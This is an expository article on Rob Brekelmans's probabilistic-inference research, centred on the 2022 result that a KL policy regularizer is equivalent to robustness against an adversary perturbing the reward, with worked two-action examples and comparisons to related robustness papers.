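# Rob Brekelmans on policy regularization as robustness to an adversarial reward

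## Brekelmans's career and early work on normalizing constants

Rob Brekelmans is a machine learning researcher who works on probabilistic inference, which involves sampling from and computing with probability distributions too complicated to handle directly. Part of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each state) by trying to earn a numerical reward. Practitioners commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from a reference policy, for reasons such as easier optimization. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that this penalty is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who can change the reward within limits. The penalized policy therefore has a guaranteed minimum payoff under a set of altered rewards, which matters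 when designers are unsure they have specified the right reward.

Brekelmans finished a PhD at the University of Southern California in 2022, working with Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan, and interned with the AI Safety Analysis team at DeepMind under Pedro Ortega and Tim Genewein, both coauthors of the 2022 paper. Brekelmans then took a postdoctoral fellowship at the Vector Institute in Toronto with Alireza Makhzani and Roger Grosse, and in January 2026 still listed that post and was on the job market. Other projects include research on optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, and a paper on sampling from language models by twisted sequential Monte Carlo that won a Best Paper Award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Nearly all of these papers are joint, and several have two first authors who contributed equally.

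The normalizing constant connects the early papers to the result about adversaries. It appears in the solution to the penalized problem.

### The regularized objective and its solution

Take one decision with a finite list of actions. Each action a has a reward r(a), and the reference policy π0 assigns it a probability π0(a). The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from π0 is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken under π:

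KL(π, π0) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π0(a)]

It is zero when the policies are equal and positive otherwise. The regularized objective is the expected reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

E[r] − (1/β) KL(π, π0)

The factor 1/β is the regularization strength, so a large β means a weak penalty. To find the best policy, define a target distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(βr(a)) and rescaling:

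π*(a) = π0(a) exp(βr(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(a) exp(βr(a))

Z is the normalizing constant, the sum that makes the probabilities total one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(a) = (1/β)[log π*(a) − log π0(a) + log Z]. Substitute this into the objective and the terms in π0 cancel:

E[r] − (1/β) KL(π, π0) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π, π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it can only lower the total. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, and its value is (1/β) log Z, called the soft value. Any other policy falls short of this maximum by its KL divergence from π*, divided by β.

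One illustration in the 2022 paper has two actions with rewards 1.1 and 0.8. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the two exponentials are 3.004 and 2.226, and Z is their average, 2.615. The optimal policy takes the better action with probability 0.574 and the worse one with probability 0.426. Its expected reward is 0.972 and its penalty is 0.011. The difference is the soft value, 0.961, which equals log 2.615. Staying at the reference incurs no penalty but has an expected reward of only 0.950. Always taking the better action gives a reward of 1.1 and a penalty of log 2, or 0.693, for a net 0.407. With β = 10, the penalty has a tenth of the weight, and the optimal probabilities become 0.953 and 0.047.

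In a longer task, the same solution holds in each state, with the immediate reward replaced by that reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

### Thermodynamic variational inference

Z is easy to compute for two actions, but in most problems of interest the sum has far too many terms to add up. Much of Brekelmans's early work is about estimating Z.

The standard case is a latent-variable model, in which a hidden variable z (twenty numbers, say) generates an observation x, such as an image. The probability of x under the model is the integral of p(x, z) over all z, which is a normalizing constant of the kind above. The reference is now q(z|x), an easily sampled approximation to the distribution of z given x. The importance weight p(x, z)/q(z|x) corrects samples from q, and its logarithm replaces the reward. At β = 1, reweighting q gives the true distribution of z given x, and Z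 equals p(x).

Statistical physicists have long had a method for such quantities, thermodynamic integration. Write Z(β) for the normalizing constant at a given β and differentiate its logarithm. Each term π0(a) exp(βr(a)) brings down a factor r(a), and dividing by Z turns the sum into an average:

d log Z / dβ = E[r], taken under the distribution reweighted at β

Since log Z is zero at β = 0, the area under the curve of E[r] from 0 to 1 is log Z at β = 1. This replaces one intractable sum with a series of averages that sampling can estimate. The slope of the curve is the variance of r, which cannot be negative, so the curve never falls. Its height at β = 0 is therefore a lower bound on the area, and its height at β = 1 is an upper bound. In the two-action case, these bounds are 0.950 and 0.972, and the true value is 0.961.

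Adding a point in the middle tightens both bounds. At β = 0.5 the expected reward is 0.961, and using two rectangles instead of one gives bounds of 0.956 and 0.967. In 2019, Vaden Masrani, Tuan Anh Le and Frank Wood turned this construction into the thermodynamic variational objective, a training objective for latent-variable models. Its one-rectangle lower bound is the evidence lower bound, the usual training objective for a variational autoencoder. Nobody had yet worked out how loose the bounds were, choosing the intermediate points required a compute-intensive search, and adding points sometimes made the trained models worse even though it should have tightened the bounds.

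In *All in the Exponential Family*, Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues (2020) showed exactly how loose the bounds are. They treated the reweighted distributions as an exponential family with parameter β, a class in which the derivatives of log Z give averages and variances. The area between the curve and each rectangle below it is then exactly a KL divergence between neighbouring distributions on the path. The gap in the lower bound is the sum of these divergences in the direction of increasing β, and the gap in the upper bound is the sum in the opposite direction. For the two actions, a single rectangle gives a lower bound that is too low by 0.0112, which is KL(π0, π*), and an upper bound that is too high by 0.0111, which is KL(π*, π0).

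Brekelmans and colleagues also used the picture to choose the intermediate points. They spaced them evenly in the height of the curve instead of evenly in β, which puts more points where the curve climbs fastest. Grosse and coauthors had proposed the same spacing in 2013 for another sampling method, where it requires a lot of computation. Here it requires little, because reweighting one batch of samples from q gives an estimate of the height at any β, and a binary search then finds the β for each desired height. The schedule adapts during training. Early on, q is a poor guess, so the curve rises steeply near β = 0 and most points cluster there. Later the curve flattens and the points spread out.

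To test the rule, they trained models with one intermediate point on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and compared their schedule with 25 fixed positions. The schedule matched the best fixed position, near β = 0.3, and did so again on MNIST's digit images. A single well-placed point gave a notable improvement over the evidence lower bound with little extra computation. In the two-action case, where the curve is almost straight, the same rule would choose a point close to 0.5.

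Performance deteriorated with many points under every placement schedule they tried. A new gradient estimator, which makes fuller use of how the score changes as the samples move, prevented this deterioration. With it, the objective did about as well as established competitors. On Omniglot, model quality was between that of two versions of the importance-weighted autoencoder, while the approximation q was closer to the true distribution. The reweighting trick remains a weakness, as the team acknowledged, because a few samples carry nearly all the weight when q is far from the target.

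### Annealing paths

Everything so far uses the geometric path from reference to target. At position β, the intermediate distribution is proportional to π0(z)^(1−β) × π1(z)^β, a weighted geometric average of the reference and target. Samplers that move through a sequence of intermediate distributions are called annealing methods, and they use the geometric path by default.

The geometric path can be a bad route between two distributions. If the ends are bell curves of unit variance centred at −10 and 10, the midpoint of the path is a bell curve centred at zero, ten standard deviations from either end, where neither has appreciable mass. An ordinary mixture of the two curves instead keeps both peaks throughout and only shifts weight between them, so a sampler has to jump across the empty middle.

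Masrani, Brekelmans and colleagues (2021), in *q-Paths*, proposed a family that runs between these extremes:

[(1−β) π0(z)^(1−q) + β π1(z)^(1−q)]^(1/(1−q))

The formula gives the mixture at q = 0 and the geometric path as q approaches 1. Earlier alternatives to the geometric path mostly required the endpoints to belong to a convenient parametric family. This formula works for any two densities one can evaluate, and standard samplers can use it directly.

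The useful values of q were very close to 1. For the well-separated bell curves, the path already begins to resemble a mixture at q = 0.98. *Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths* (2020), an earlier short version, reports that for an easier pair, centred at −4 and 4, q = 0.90 gave a better estimate of the normalizing constant than either extreme. The larger tests used Bayesian logistic regression on two datasets, one of diabetes records and one of sonar signals, and measured the median error in the log normalizing constant. In one setting with ten evenly spaced intermediate steps, the error dropped from 79.0 on the geometric path to 10.8 on the best q-path. With adaptive spacing, the errors were already small and q-paths reduced them by less, in one case from 2.5 to 1.6.

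These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because "best" means the best of 20 values of q, judged against the known answer. With q chosen this way, q-paths won in eleven of twelve settings. Masrani and colleagues also tried a rule for choosing q that does not use the known answer. It beat the geometric path in eight of the twelve settings, usually by less than the spread between runs. In the setting just mentioned, it gave an error of 80.6, slightly worse than the default. So a better path often exists, but the rule does not reliably find it. Results were more encouraging in a different task, evaluating a trained model on Omniglot, where q = 0.994 and q = 0.996 gave tighter bounds than the geometric path at every number of intermediate steps tested.

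Why should averages of densities be natural stopping points at all? For the geometric path, Grosse and coauthors had supplied an answer in 2013. The intermediate distribution at β is the π that minimizes

(1−β) KL(π, π0) + β KL(π, π1)

This weighs distance from the start against distance from the end. It is also equivalent to the regularized objective. Expanding the logarithms gives KL(π, π0) − β E[log(π1/π0)], and minimizing that is the same as maximizing expected reward minus (1/β) KL(π, π0), with log(π1/π0) as the reward. Each distribution on the geometric path is thus an optimal regularized policy, and moving along the path relaxes the penalty.

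Brekelmans and Nielsen (2022), in *Variational Representations of Annealing Paths*, extended this account to a much wider class of paths. These paths use quasi-arithmetic means, which apply an increasing function to both densities, average the results and invert the function. The logarithm gives the geometric path, and suitable powers give the q-paths. They measured distance with Bregman divergences, a family that includes KL divergence. Each is the gap between a convex function and its tangent drawn at another point. Their main theorem is that the quasi-arithmetic mean is the unique minimizer of the weighted average divergence to the two ends, provided that the divergence acts on the transformed densities. Any other choice raises that average by exactly its own divergence from the optimum, as with the suboptimal policy above. The theorem links each choice of path to a choice of divergence,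 but it does not determine which path to use, since every path in the class is optimal by its own measure of distance. The 2022 paper on adversaries uses the same family of divergences for penalties other than KL.

### Bounding mutual information

This early work also estimates mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. For x and z, it is the average of log [p(x, z) / (p(x)p(z))], in nats when the logarithm is natural. For a model that generates images x from hidden variables z, it measures how much an image reveals about the z that produced it. If p(x|z) is known, the only difficult term is the average of log p(x), so the problem is again to estimate the log of a normalizing constant.

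Many popular estimators are contrastive. They take a pair (x, z) drawn from the model, add K − 1 unrelated values of z, and use a scoring function, the critic, to distinguish the original z from the others. The estimate is the average log ratio of the original z's score to the mean score of all K candidates. Because scores are positive and the original z is one of the candidates, the mean is at least 1/K of its score, so the ratio cannot exceed K. The estimate therefore cannot exceed log K, however good the critic is or how large the true value is. This limit is 6.9 nats with a thousand candidates and only 13.8 with a million.

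In *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, the long version of a paper at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations, Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed that this limit still applies when the candidates come from a learned approximation q(z|x). The approximation raises the single-sample bound, but K samples still add at most log K to it, so closing a gap of D nats takes on the order of exp(D) samples.

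Annealing avoids the exponential growth in computation by using intermediate distributions instead of more candidates. A forward run starts with a sample from an easy distribution, moves it through T steps towards the target and accumulates a log importance weight, whose average is a lower bound on log p(x). A backward run starts from an exact sample of the target and retraces the steps, which gives an upper bound. Exact samples are normally hard to get, but if z is drawn from a generative model and x is then generated from z, that z is an exact sample given that x. Because log p(x) enters mutual information with a minus sign, its lower bound gives an upper bound on mutual information, and its upper bound gives a lower bound.

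Brekelmans and colleagues proved that the distance between the two bounds on log p(x) is

(1/T) [KL(π1, π0) + KL(π0, π1)]

provided that the steps are evenly spaced on the geometric path and that every transition produces a perfect sample of its intermediate distribution. The reason is visible in the two-action case. Under perfect transitions the forward and backward averages are the lower and upper rectangle sums, and their difference is the rise of the curve divided by the number of rectangles: 0.022 with one, 0.011 with two. Real transitions are imperfect, so the formula describes an ideal. The steps also have to run one after another, whereas extra samples can run in parallel. The team's advice was to raise K until the hardware is full and put the remaining computation into T.

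Their experiments measured the mutual information of variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) trained on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives lower and upper bounds in nats. Both methods start from a learned Gaussian approximation. Annealing used 30,000 intermediate distributions for MNIST and 100,000 for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Hidden variables | One million samples | Annealing |
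|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST VAE | 2 | 9.09 to 9.09 | 9.09 to 9.09 |
| MNIST VAE | 100 | 58.35 to 83.39 | 80.77 to 80.80 |
| MNIST GAN | 100 | 16.98 to 58.04 | 26.53 to 26.54 |
| CIFAR GAN | 10 | 30.73 to 73.36 | 72.85 to 73.54 |
| CIFAR GAN | 100 | 33.81 to 5,271.56 | 479.27 to 484.84 |

Plain sampling is adequate when the true value is small, but it fails in the last row. The single-sample lower bound there is 20 nats, and matching the annealed bound would take at least e^460 samples, or about 10^200. Annealing also needs a long path. With 500 intermediate distributions, the bounds for the same model were still far apart, at 145 and 2,787.

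This does not contradict David McAllester and Karl Stratos's 2020 theorem that any estimator working from samples alone needs exponentially many of them to certify a large mutual information. The theorem does not cover annealing, which also requires the formula for the joint density. That formula is available for a model one has built, but generally not for real-world data.

For cases where only the distribution of z is known, Brekelmans and colleagues offered a weaker substitute. They learned a critic T(x, z) and reweighted a base distribution by exp(T), the same form as the optimal policy. Training needs samples from the reweighted distribution, which they drew using short Markov chains started at the true z. On MNIST models with 20 hidden variables, this method underestimated the mutual information by 11% for the VAE and 24% for the GAN. Its estimates were still 32% and 50% higher, respectively,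 than those from their best contrastive alternative.

To find out whether the gain came from better evaluation or from a better critic, they evaluated contrastively trained critics by annealing, which removes the log K ceiling. The estimates barely improved, and remained 31% and 46% below the true values. The contrastive objective had limited what the critics learned as well as how high the estimates could go.

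## How a policy regularizer acts as an adversary on the reward

In a 2022 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Brekelmans and colleagues showed that the penalty (1/β) KL(π, π0) equals the largest loss an imagined adversary can inflict by changing the reward within certain limits. They derived this using the convex conjugate, a standard tool in optimization.

### Rewriting the penalty

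The conjugate of a convex function f is another function, f*, defined by

f*(y) = max over x of [xy − f(x)]

It is the greatest height by which a straight line through the origin with slope y rises above the curve f. For well-behaved convex functions, taking the conjugate twice gives back the original:

f(x) = max over y of [xy − f*(y)]

This works because a convex curve equals the highest of its tangent lines at each point, and xy − f*(y) is the tangent with slope y. For example, if f(x) = x², the conjugate is f*(y) = y²/4. At x = 3, the slope y = 6 maximizes xy − f*(y) and gives 18 − 9 = 9, which is f(3).

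Brekelmans and colleagues applied this to the KL penalty. The action probabilities π(a) take the place of x, and a list of numbers Δr(a), one for each action, takes the place of y. To find the conjugate, maximize Σ π(a)Δr(a) minus the penalty. The maximization runs over all nonnegative lists π, including those that do not sum to one, so the KL divergence needs an extra term, Σ π0(a) − Σ π(a), which vanishes when both lists do sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

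Δr(a) = (1/β) log [π(a) / π0(a)], or equivalently π(a) = π0(a) exp(βΔr(a))

Substituting this back gives the conjugate:

C(Δr) = (1/β) [Σ π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) − 1]

The second conjugation then turns the penalty into a maximum:

(1/β) KL(π, π0) = max over Δr of [Σ π(a)Δr(a) − C(Δr)]

Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum, so the regularized objective becomes

E[r] − (1/β) KL(π, π0) = min over Δr of [E[r − Δr] + C(Δr)]

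The right-hand side describes a game between the agent and an adversary. The agent picks a policy π to maximize the total. The adversary tries to minimize it by picking a reward perturbation Δr, the amount subtracted from each action's reward, and incurs a penalty C for doing so.

In the two-action example at β = 1, the optimal policy has probabilities 0.574 and 0.426 and a regularization penalty of 0.011. If the adversary subtracts 0.1 from the better action's reward and adds 0.1 to the worse one's, expected reward falls by 0.015, but the adversary incurs its own penalty of 0.005, for a net gain of 0.010. Subtracting 0.3 from both rewards lowers expected reward by 0.3 but incurs a penalty of 0.350, so the adversary would do better to leave the rewards unchanged. Its best choice is to subtract 0.139 from the better action's reward and add 0.161 to the worse one's. This lowers expected reward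 by 0.011 with no penalty to the adversary, so its net gain equals the policy's regularization penalty.

### The robust set and the performance guarantee

The cost is zero at the adversary's best choice for any policy, since there π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) equals π(a), which sums to one. The adversary therefore loses nothing by considering only perturbations whose cost is zero or negative. The first proposition in the paper uses this fact to replace the cost with a hard limit. Under KL regularization, the adversary may choose any Δr that satisfies

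Σ π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1

The modified rewards r' = r − Δr that meet this condition make up the robust set. For every r' in the set,

E[r'] ≥ E[r] − (1/β) KL(π, π0)

The left side is the expected reward, with no penalty, under the modified reward function. The right side is the regularized objective under the original reward function. The inequality holds because the penalty is a maximum over all perturbations, so it is at least E[Δr] − C(Δr) for any Δr. If C(Δr) is zero or negative, the expected loss E[Δr] cannot exceed the penalty.

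The guarantee applies to every policy, and the condition on Δr does not depend on π. Maximizing the regularized objective therefore selects the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over one fixed set of rewards. In the example, always taking the better action guarantees only 0.407, against 0.961 for the optimal policy, because the adversary can reduce that action's reward by almost 0.693.

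The condition also requires the adversary to offset every decrease in one action's reward with an increase in another's. An unchanged action contributes π0(a) to the sum, which cannot exceed one, while a reduced reward contributes more and an increased reward less. Because the exponential is convex, larger decreases require disproportionately larger increases. At β = 1, taking 0.4 off the better action's reward requires adding at least 0.677 to the other's. The optimal policy then earns 1.031, well above its guaranteed minimum. No action's reward can fall by more than (1/β) log(1/π0(a)), because its own term in the sum would then exceed one.

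### The worst case

The second proposition identifies the most damaging perturbation for any given policy. In general it is the derivative of the penalty. For KL divergence, it is the expression that came out of the conjugate:

Δr(a) = (1/β) log [π(a) / π0(a)]

The adversary lowers the reward of each action that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of each action that the policy takes less often. The average reduction in reward over the policy's actions equals the penalty. Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's from the reward at each step, so in effect they train on the adversary's worst-case reward.

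The table gives the worst case for the optimal policy in the two-action example at three values of β. The last column is (1/β) log 2, the upper bound on any decrease.

| β | Probabilities | Soft value | Δr, better action | Δr, worse action | Limit on any decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507, 0.493 | 0.951 | 0.149 | −0.151 | 6.931 |
| 1 | 0.574, 0.426 | 0.961 | 0.139 | −0.161 | 0.693 |
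| 10 | 0.953, 0.047 | 1.036 | 0.064 | −0.236 | 0.069 |

Both lower rows meet the condition exactly. At β = 1, the exponentials of 0.139 and −0.161 are 1.149 and 0.851, which average to one. At β = 10, the exponentials of 0.644 and −2.355 are 1.905 and 0.095, which also average to one. The policy's probability for each action is half of that action's exponential.

The allowed decrease in reward shrinks as β grows because β multiplies Δr inside the exponential. At β = 1, the better action's reward can fall by 0.139. At β = 10, the same decrease would make that action's term alone about 2, and no increase in the other action's reward could bring the sum back to one. The worst-case formula leads to the same conclusion. A probability cannot exceed one, so the log ratio for the better action cannot exceed log 2, and dividing it by a larger β gives a smaller maximum decrease.

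The perturbations allowed at β = 10 are a strict subset of those allowed at β = 1, so weaker regularization (β = 10) gives a higher guaranteed reward, 1.036 instead of 0.961, over a smaller set of reward functions.

The worst case also depends on the reference policy. Brekelmans and colleagues repeated their plots with a reference that takes the better action two thirds of the time. At β = 1, the worst case for the new optimal policy lowers the better action's reward by only 0.090 and raises the worse action's reward by 0.210. The limit on how far the better action's reward can be lowered falls from 0.693 to 0.405.

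Their plots put the better action's modified reward on the horizontal axis and the worse action's on the vertical axis. The robust set is everything on or above a curved boundary. At β = 0.1 the boundary is almost a straight line. As β grows, it approaches a right angle with its corner at the original rewards, so in the limit the policy is robust only to reward increases. The worst case lies where the boundary crosses the diagonal. The boundary's slope there is −1.35 at β = 1 and −20.1 at β = 10, and the magnitude of the slope is the ratio of the policy's two probabilities.

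### Indifference

The worst case lies on the diagonal because the two modified rewards are equal. At β = 1, both equal the soft value, 0.961 (1.1 − 0.139 and 0.8 + 0.161). At β = 10, both are 1.036. Against this perturbation, the agent would earn the same from either action, so it cannot gain by changing its policy. The adversary cannot gain by changing the perturbation either, because this one is already the worst for that policy. The policy and perturbation therefore form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can improve by acting alone. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee pointed out this property for single decisions in 2014.

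The agent is indifferent between the actions only under the optimal policy. Suppose an agent at β = 1 takes the better action with probability 0.7, which is more often than optimal. The worst case subtracts 0.336 from that action's reward and adds 0.511 to the other's. The modified rewards are then 0.764 and 1.311, so the agent would prefer the second action. The guarantee still holds, but at 0.928 instead of the optimal policy's 0.961.

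### From one decision to many

In a longer task, a policy also affects which states the agent reaches. Brekelmans and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its state-action visitation frequencies, μ(a, s), which measure how often the agent is in state s and takes action a. A visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to one. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry about half the total weight.

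The advantage of this description is that the expected discounted reward, scaled by 1 − γ, is just Σ μ(a, s) r(a, s), as in a single decision. The frequencies must also be consistent with the way the environment moves between states:

Σ over a of μ(a, s) = (1 − γ) ν0(s) + γ Σ P(s | a', s') μ(a', s')

Here ν0(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | a', s') is the probability of arriving there after taking action a' in state s'. The equation equates visits to a state with starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. Any frequencies that satisfy it correspond to a policy, obtained by dividing μ(a, s) by the total for the state, μ(s). The regularized objective is then

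Σ μ(a, s) r(a, s) − (1/β) Σ μ(s) KL(π(·|s), π0(·|s))

The single-decision argument now applies in each state. The adversary must satisfy Σ π0(a|s) exp(βΔr(a, s)) ≤ 1 separately in every state, so an increase in one state cannot pay for a decrease in another. Within each state, the expected loss is at most that state's penalty. The adversary changes only rewards, which leaves the visitation frequencies of a given policy as they were, so weighting these inequalities by μ(s) and adding them up gives the guarantee for the whole task:

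E[Σ γ^t r'(a_t, s_t)] ≥ E[Σ γ^t (r(a_t, s_t) − (1/β) log [π(a_t|s_t) / π0(a_t|s_t)])]

Both averages are over the paths that π produces in the environment.

Some methods instead penalize the divergence of the visitation frequencies from a reference μ0(a, s). With KL divergence, the worst case keeps the same form, (1/β) log [μ(a, s) / μ0(a, s)], but a single condition now sums over all states and actions, so the adversary can offset a reward decrease in one state with an increase in another.

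### The advantage and path consistency

The third proposition expresses the worst case for the optimal policy in terms of values instead of probabilities. Let V(s) be the soft value when starting from state s. Let Q(a, s) = r(a, s) + γE[V(s')] be the immediate reward for an action plus the discounted soft value of the next state s'. For every action to which the optimal policy gives positive probability,

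Δr(a, s) = Q(a, s) − V(s)

Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the state's overall value. The adversary removes this advantage, leaving every such action with the same modified value, V(s). In the two-action example, Q is the reward itself, so the action with reward 1.1 has an advantage of 1.1 − 0.961 = 0.139.

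Hisham Husain, Kamil Ciosek and Ryota Tomioka had already derived, in 2021, an adversary whose perturbations depend on the values of states instead of on the policy. The proposition shows that the policy-based and value-based perturbations coincide at the optimum. Combining it with the worst-case formula for KL gives

r(a, s) + γE[V(s')] − (1/β) log [π(a|s) / π0(a|s)] = V(s)

This is the path consistency condition, which Ofir Nachum and coauthors used in 2017 to train policies. They adjusted the policy and the value estimates together to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. In the adversarial reading, a policy and its values are consistent when the worst-case perturbation leaves the agent indifferent between actions in every state.

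Indifference also extends to whole sequences of actions. Rearranging the condition gives a modified reward of V(s) − γE[V(s')]. In the discounted sum of these rewards along a path, each later value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels on average. Only the value of the starting state remains, so every policy earns the same expected total under the worst-case reward.

### Other divergences

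The method also works for the α-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL. For two policies whose probabilities sum to one,

D_α = [1 − Σ π0(a)^(1−α) π(a)^α] / [α(1 − α)]

The α-divergence approaches KL(π, π0) as α approaches 1, and KL(π0, π) as α approaches 0. The worst-case perturbation has the same structure as before, except that a power function of π(a)/π0(a) replaces the logarithm and an extra term is added, which is the same for all actions in a state and vanishes for KL. The robust set again consists of the perturbations for which the regularizer's conjugate is at most zero, but its boundary no longer has a simple formula. Brekelmans and colleagues traced the boundary by searching over pairs of perturbations and solving a numerical optimization for each. At β = 10, the set was wider than KL's for α = −1 and narrower for α = 3.

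For some values of α, the optimal policy can give an action zero probability. KL regularization rules this out for any action the reference might take, as long as rewards are finite, because the marginal penalty grows without bound as the action's probability approaches zero. At α = 2, the marginal penalty stays finite. In the two-action example with α = 2, β = 10 and a uniform reference, the optimal policy always takes the better action. It still incurs a penalty of 0.05, which lowers its value from 1.1 to 1.05.

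The worst-case perturbation in this case is 0.05 for the better action and −0.15 for the worse one, which makes the modified rewards 1.05 and 0.95. The agent is not indifferent, since it strictly prefers the action it always takes. The full version of the third proposition allows for this with a correction, λ(a, s):

Δr(a, s) = Q(a, s) − V(s) + λ(a, s)

The correction is never negative, and it is zero for any action with positive probability. For the worse action here it is 0.1, and 0.8 − 1.05 + 0.1 gives the required −0.15. An agent must be indifferent between the actions it takes with positive probability, but an action it never takes can be worse.

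### The grid-world experiment

The paper's experiments illustrate the theory on small problems. Only one involves a sequence of decisions. It uses a grid world, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent earns +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into water and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. It is equally likely to start in any state. Brekelmans and colleagues trained it by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate of Q for every state and action and updates it from experience. They used a uniform reference policy, which gives each of the four moves equal probability, and three regularization strengths, β = 0.2, 1 and 10. The adversary can therefore lower any reward by at most (1/β) log 4, which is 6.93, 1.39 and 0.139 respectively.

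They then applied the worst-case formula to each trained policy and coloured every move on the board by its perturbation. In the square to the left of the goal, at β = 0.2 and β = 1, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, towards the goal, and raises the reward for moving up or down, towards the water. At β = 10 the perturbations are weaker, and the policy nearly always takes the best move. The most strongly regularized policy withstands the strongest adversary, but its regularized objective is lower, so the minimum it guarantees is lower too.

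To check the training, they subtracted each perturbation from the corresponding Q. In every square, and at all three strengths, the result was the same for all four moves, as path consistency requires of an optimal policy. This result is the square's soft value, so it differed from square to square.

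## What the guarantee covers when the reward is misspecified

The guarantee holds for every reward function in the robust set, but designers' errors may fall outside it. Its practical value depends on which errors the set contains and how much protection remains against the others. Earlier papers on regularization defined the set differently, and one reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of a stronger penalty.

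### Earlier work on reward robustness

Researchers knew before 2022 that regularization protects against changes in the reward. Ortega and Lee's 2014 paper included the KL penalty, the adversary and the agent's indifference, but only for single decisions. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved robustness for longer tasks and any convex penalty. Neither paper described the robust set. Husain and colleagues also trained agents on altered rewards and measured their performance under the true ones. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, agents did better with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many actions, than without one, but too large a bonus lowered performance.

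Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, instead began with the set of rewards to guard against and derived the penalty from it. For instance, if the rewards in a state may change by any vector of length up to α, the penalty is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. They also handled uncertainty about how the environment moves between states, which the 2022 paper leaves out, by adding a second penalty that depends on state values. Using penalties also made the computation faster. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalties and 54.8 seconds when the program solved a worst-case problem at every update, and both methods gave the same values.

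For the KL penalty, Derman and colleagues' set has a separate limit for each action:

Δr(a) ≤ (1/β) log [π(a) / π0(a)]

In Derman and colleagues' set, no reward may be below its worst-case value. In the two-action example at β = 1, both modified rewards must therefore be at least 0.961. The original rewards, 1.1 and 0.8, are outside this set because 0.8 is too low. In 2022, Brekelmans and colleagues derived a larger set from the penalty. It includes the original rewards and allows a larger decrease for one action if the other's reward rises enough. Both sets have the same worst case, so they correspond to the same penalty. But Derman and colleagues' set changes with the policy, while the larger set is fixed, which suits misspecification better because a designer's error does not depend on which policy the agent ends up with.

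The 2022 paper's main additions were thus the explicit sets for KL and the α-divergences with any reference policy, and the proof that the policy-based and value-based accounts of the adversary agree at the optimum. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a follow-up to Derman and colleagues' paper, lists the 2022 paper as one of only four earlier works known to relate robustness to regularization in reinforcement learning.

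### Entropy and the missing reference policy

Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, (1/β)H(π) with H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), instead of subtracting a KL penalty. If the reference policy π0 is uniform over n actions, then KL(π, π0) = log n − H(π), so the two objectives differ only by the constant (1/β) log n and have the same optimal policy.

Their robust sets differ, however. In 2021 Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine analysed the entropy bonus and arrived at a condition on the adversary without a reference policy:

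Σ exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1

No term can exceed one, so no Δr can be positive. A policy with this guarantee is therefore robust only to reward increases. The set also excludes the original reward, because leaving every reward unchanged makes the sum n. In the two-action example at β = 1, the worst case raises both rewards to 1.654, which equals the regularized objective and is higher than either action's original reward.

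The set also shrinks as regularization gets stronger, which corresponds to a smaller β. If the adversary raises the rewards of all n actions equally, it must raise them by at least (1/β) log n. For two actions, that minimum is 0.07 at β = 10 and 6.93 at β = 0.1. Eysenbach and Levine concluded that more entropy regularization can make a policy less robust.

Brekelmans and colleagues traced this conclusion to the missing constant. Restoring the uniform reference multiplies each exponential by 1/n, which lowers every modified reward on the boundary by (1/β) log n. The set then includes the original reward and grows with the penalty. Both calculations are correct, but for the same policy, the entropy version guarantees a higher payoff over a smaller set of rewards. The KL version is more informative for a designer because its set includes the reward used in training and some worse rewards.

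### Errors outside the robust set

Brekelmans and colleagues suggested that an agent could use regularization to express uncertainty about its reward. They mentioned applying this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, and to learning from human preferences, which fits a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs. In both cases, r is the estimated reward used in training, r' is the true reward, and Δr is the error, which is positive where the estimate is too high.

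The adversary must offset every decrease in reward with an increase, but real errors need not balance in this way. An error that only overstates rewards therefore lies outside the robust set. Overstatement is also the dangerous kind of error, because training moves the policy towards whatever has an overstated reward.

A correction term extends the guarantee to any error. For a given Δr, let

c = (1/β) log Σ π0(a) exp(βΔr(a))

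Subtracting c from every Δr(a) makes the sum exactly one, so the shifted error is in the robust set and the guarantee applies to it. Undoing the shift gives

E[r'] ≥ E[r] − (1/β) KL(π, π0) − (1/β) log E0[exp(βΔr)]

where E0 is the average under the reference policy. This bound is a deduction from the constraint, not one of the 2022 paper's three main propositions. The correction has the same form as the soft value, with the error in place of the reward. It is therefore the most that any policy could gain, net of the penalty, by pursuing the error alone. As β approaches zero it tends to the average error under the reference policy, and as β grows it tends to the largest error.

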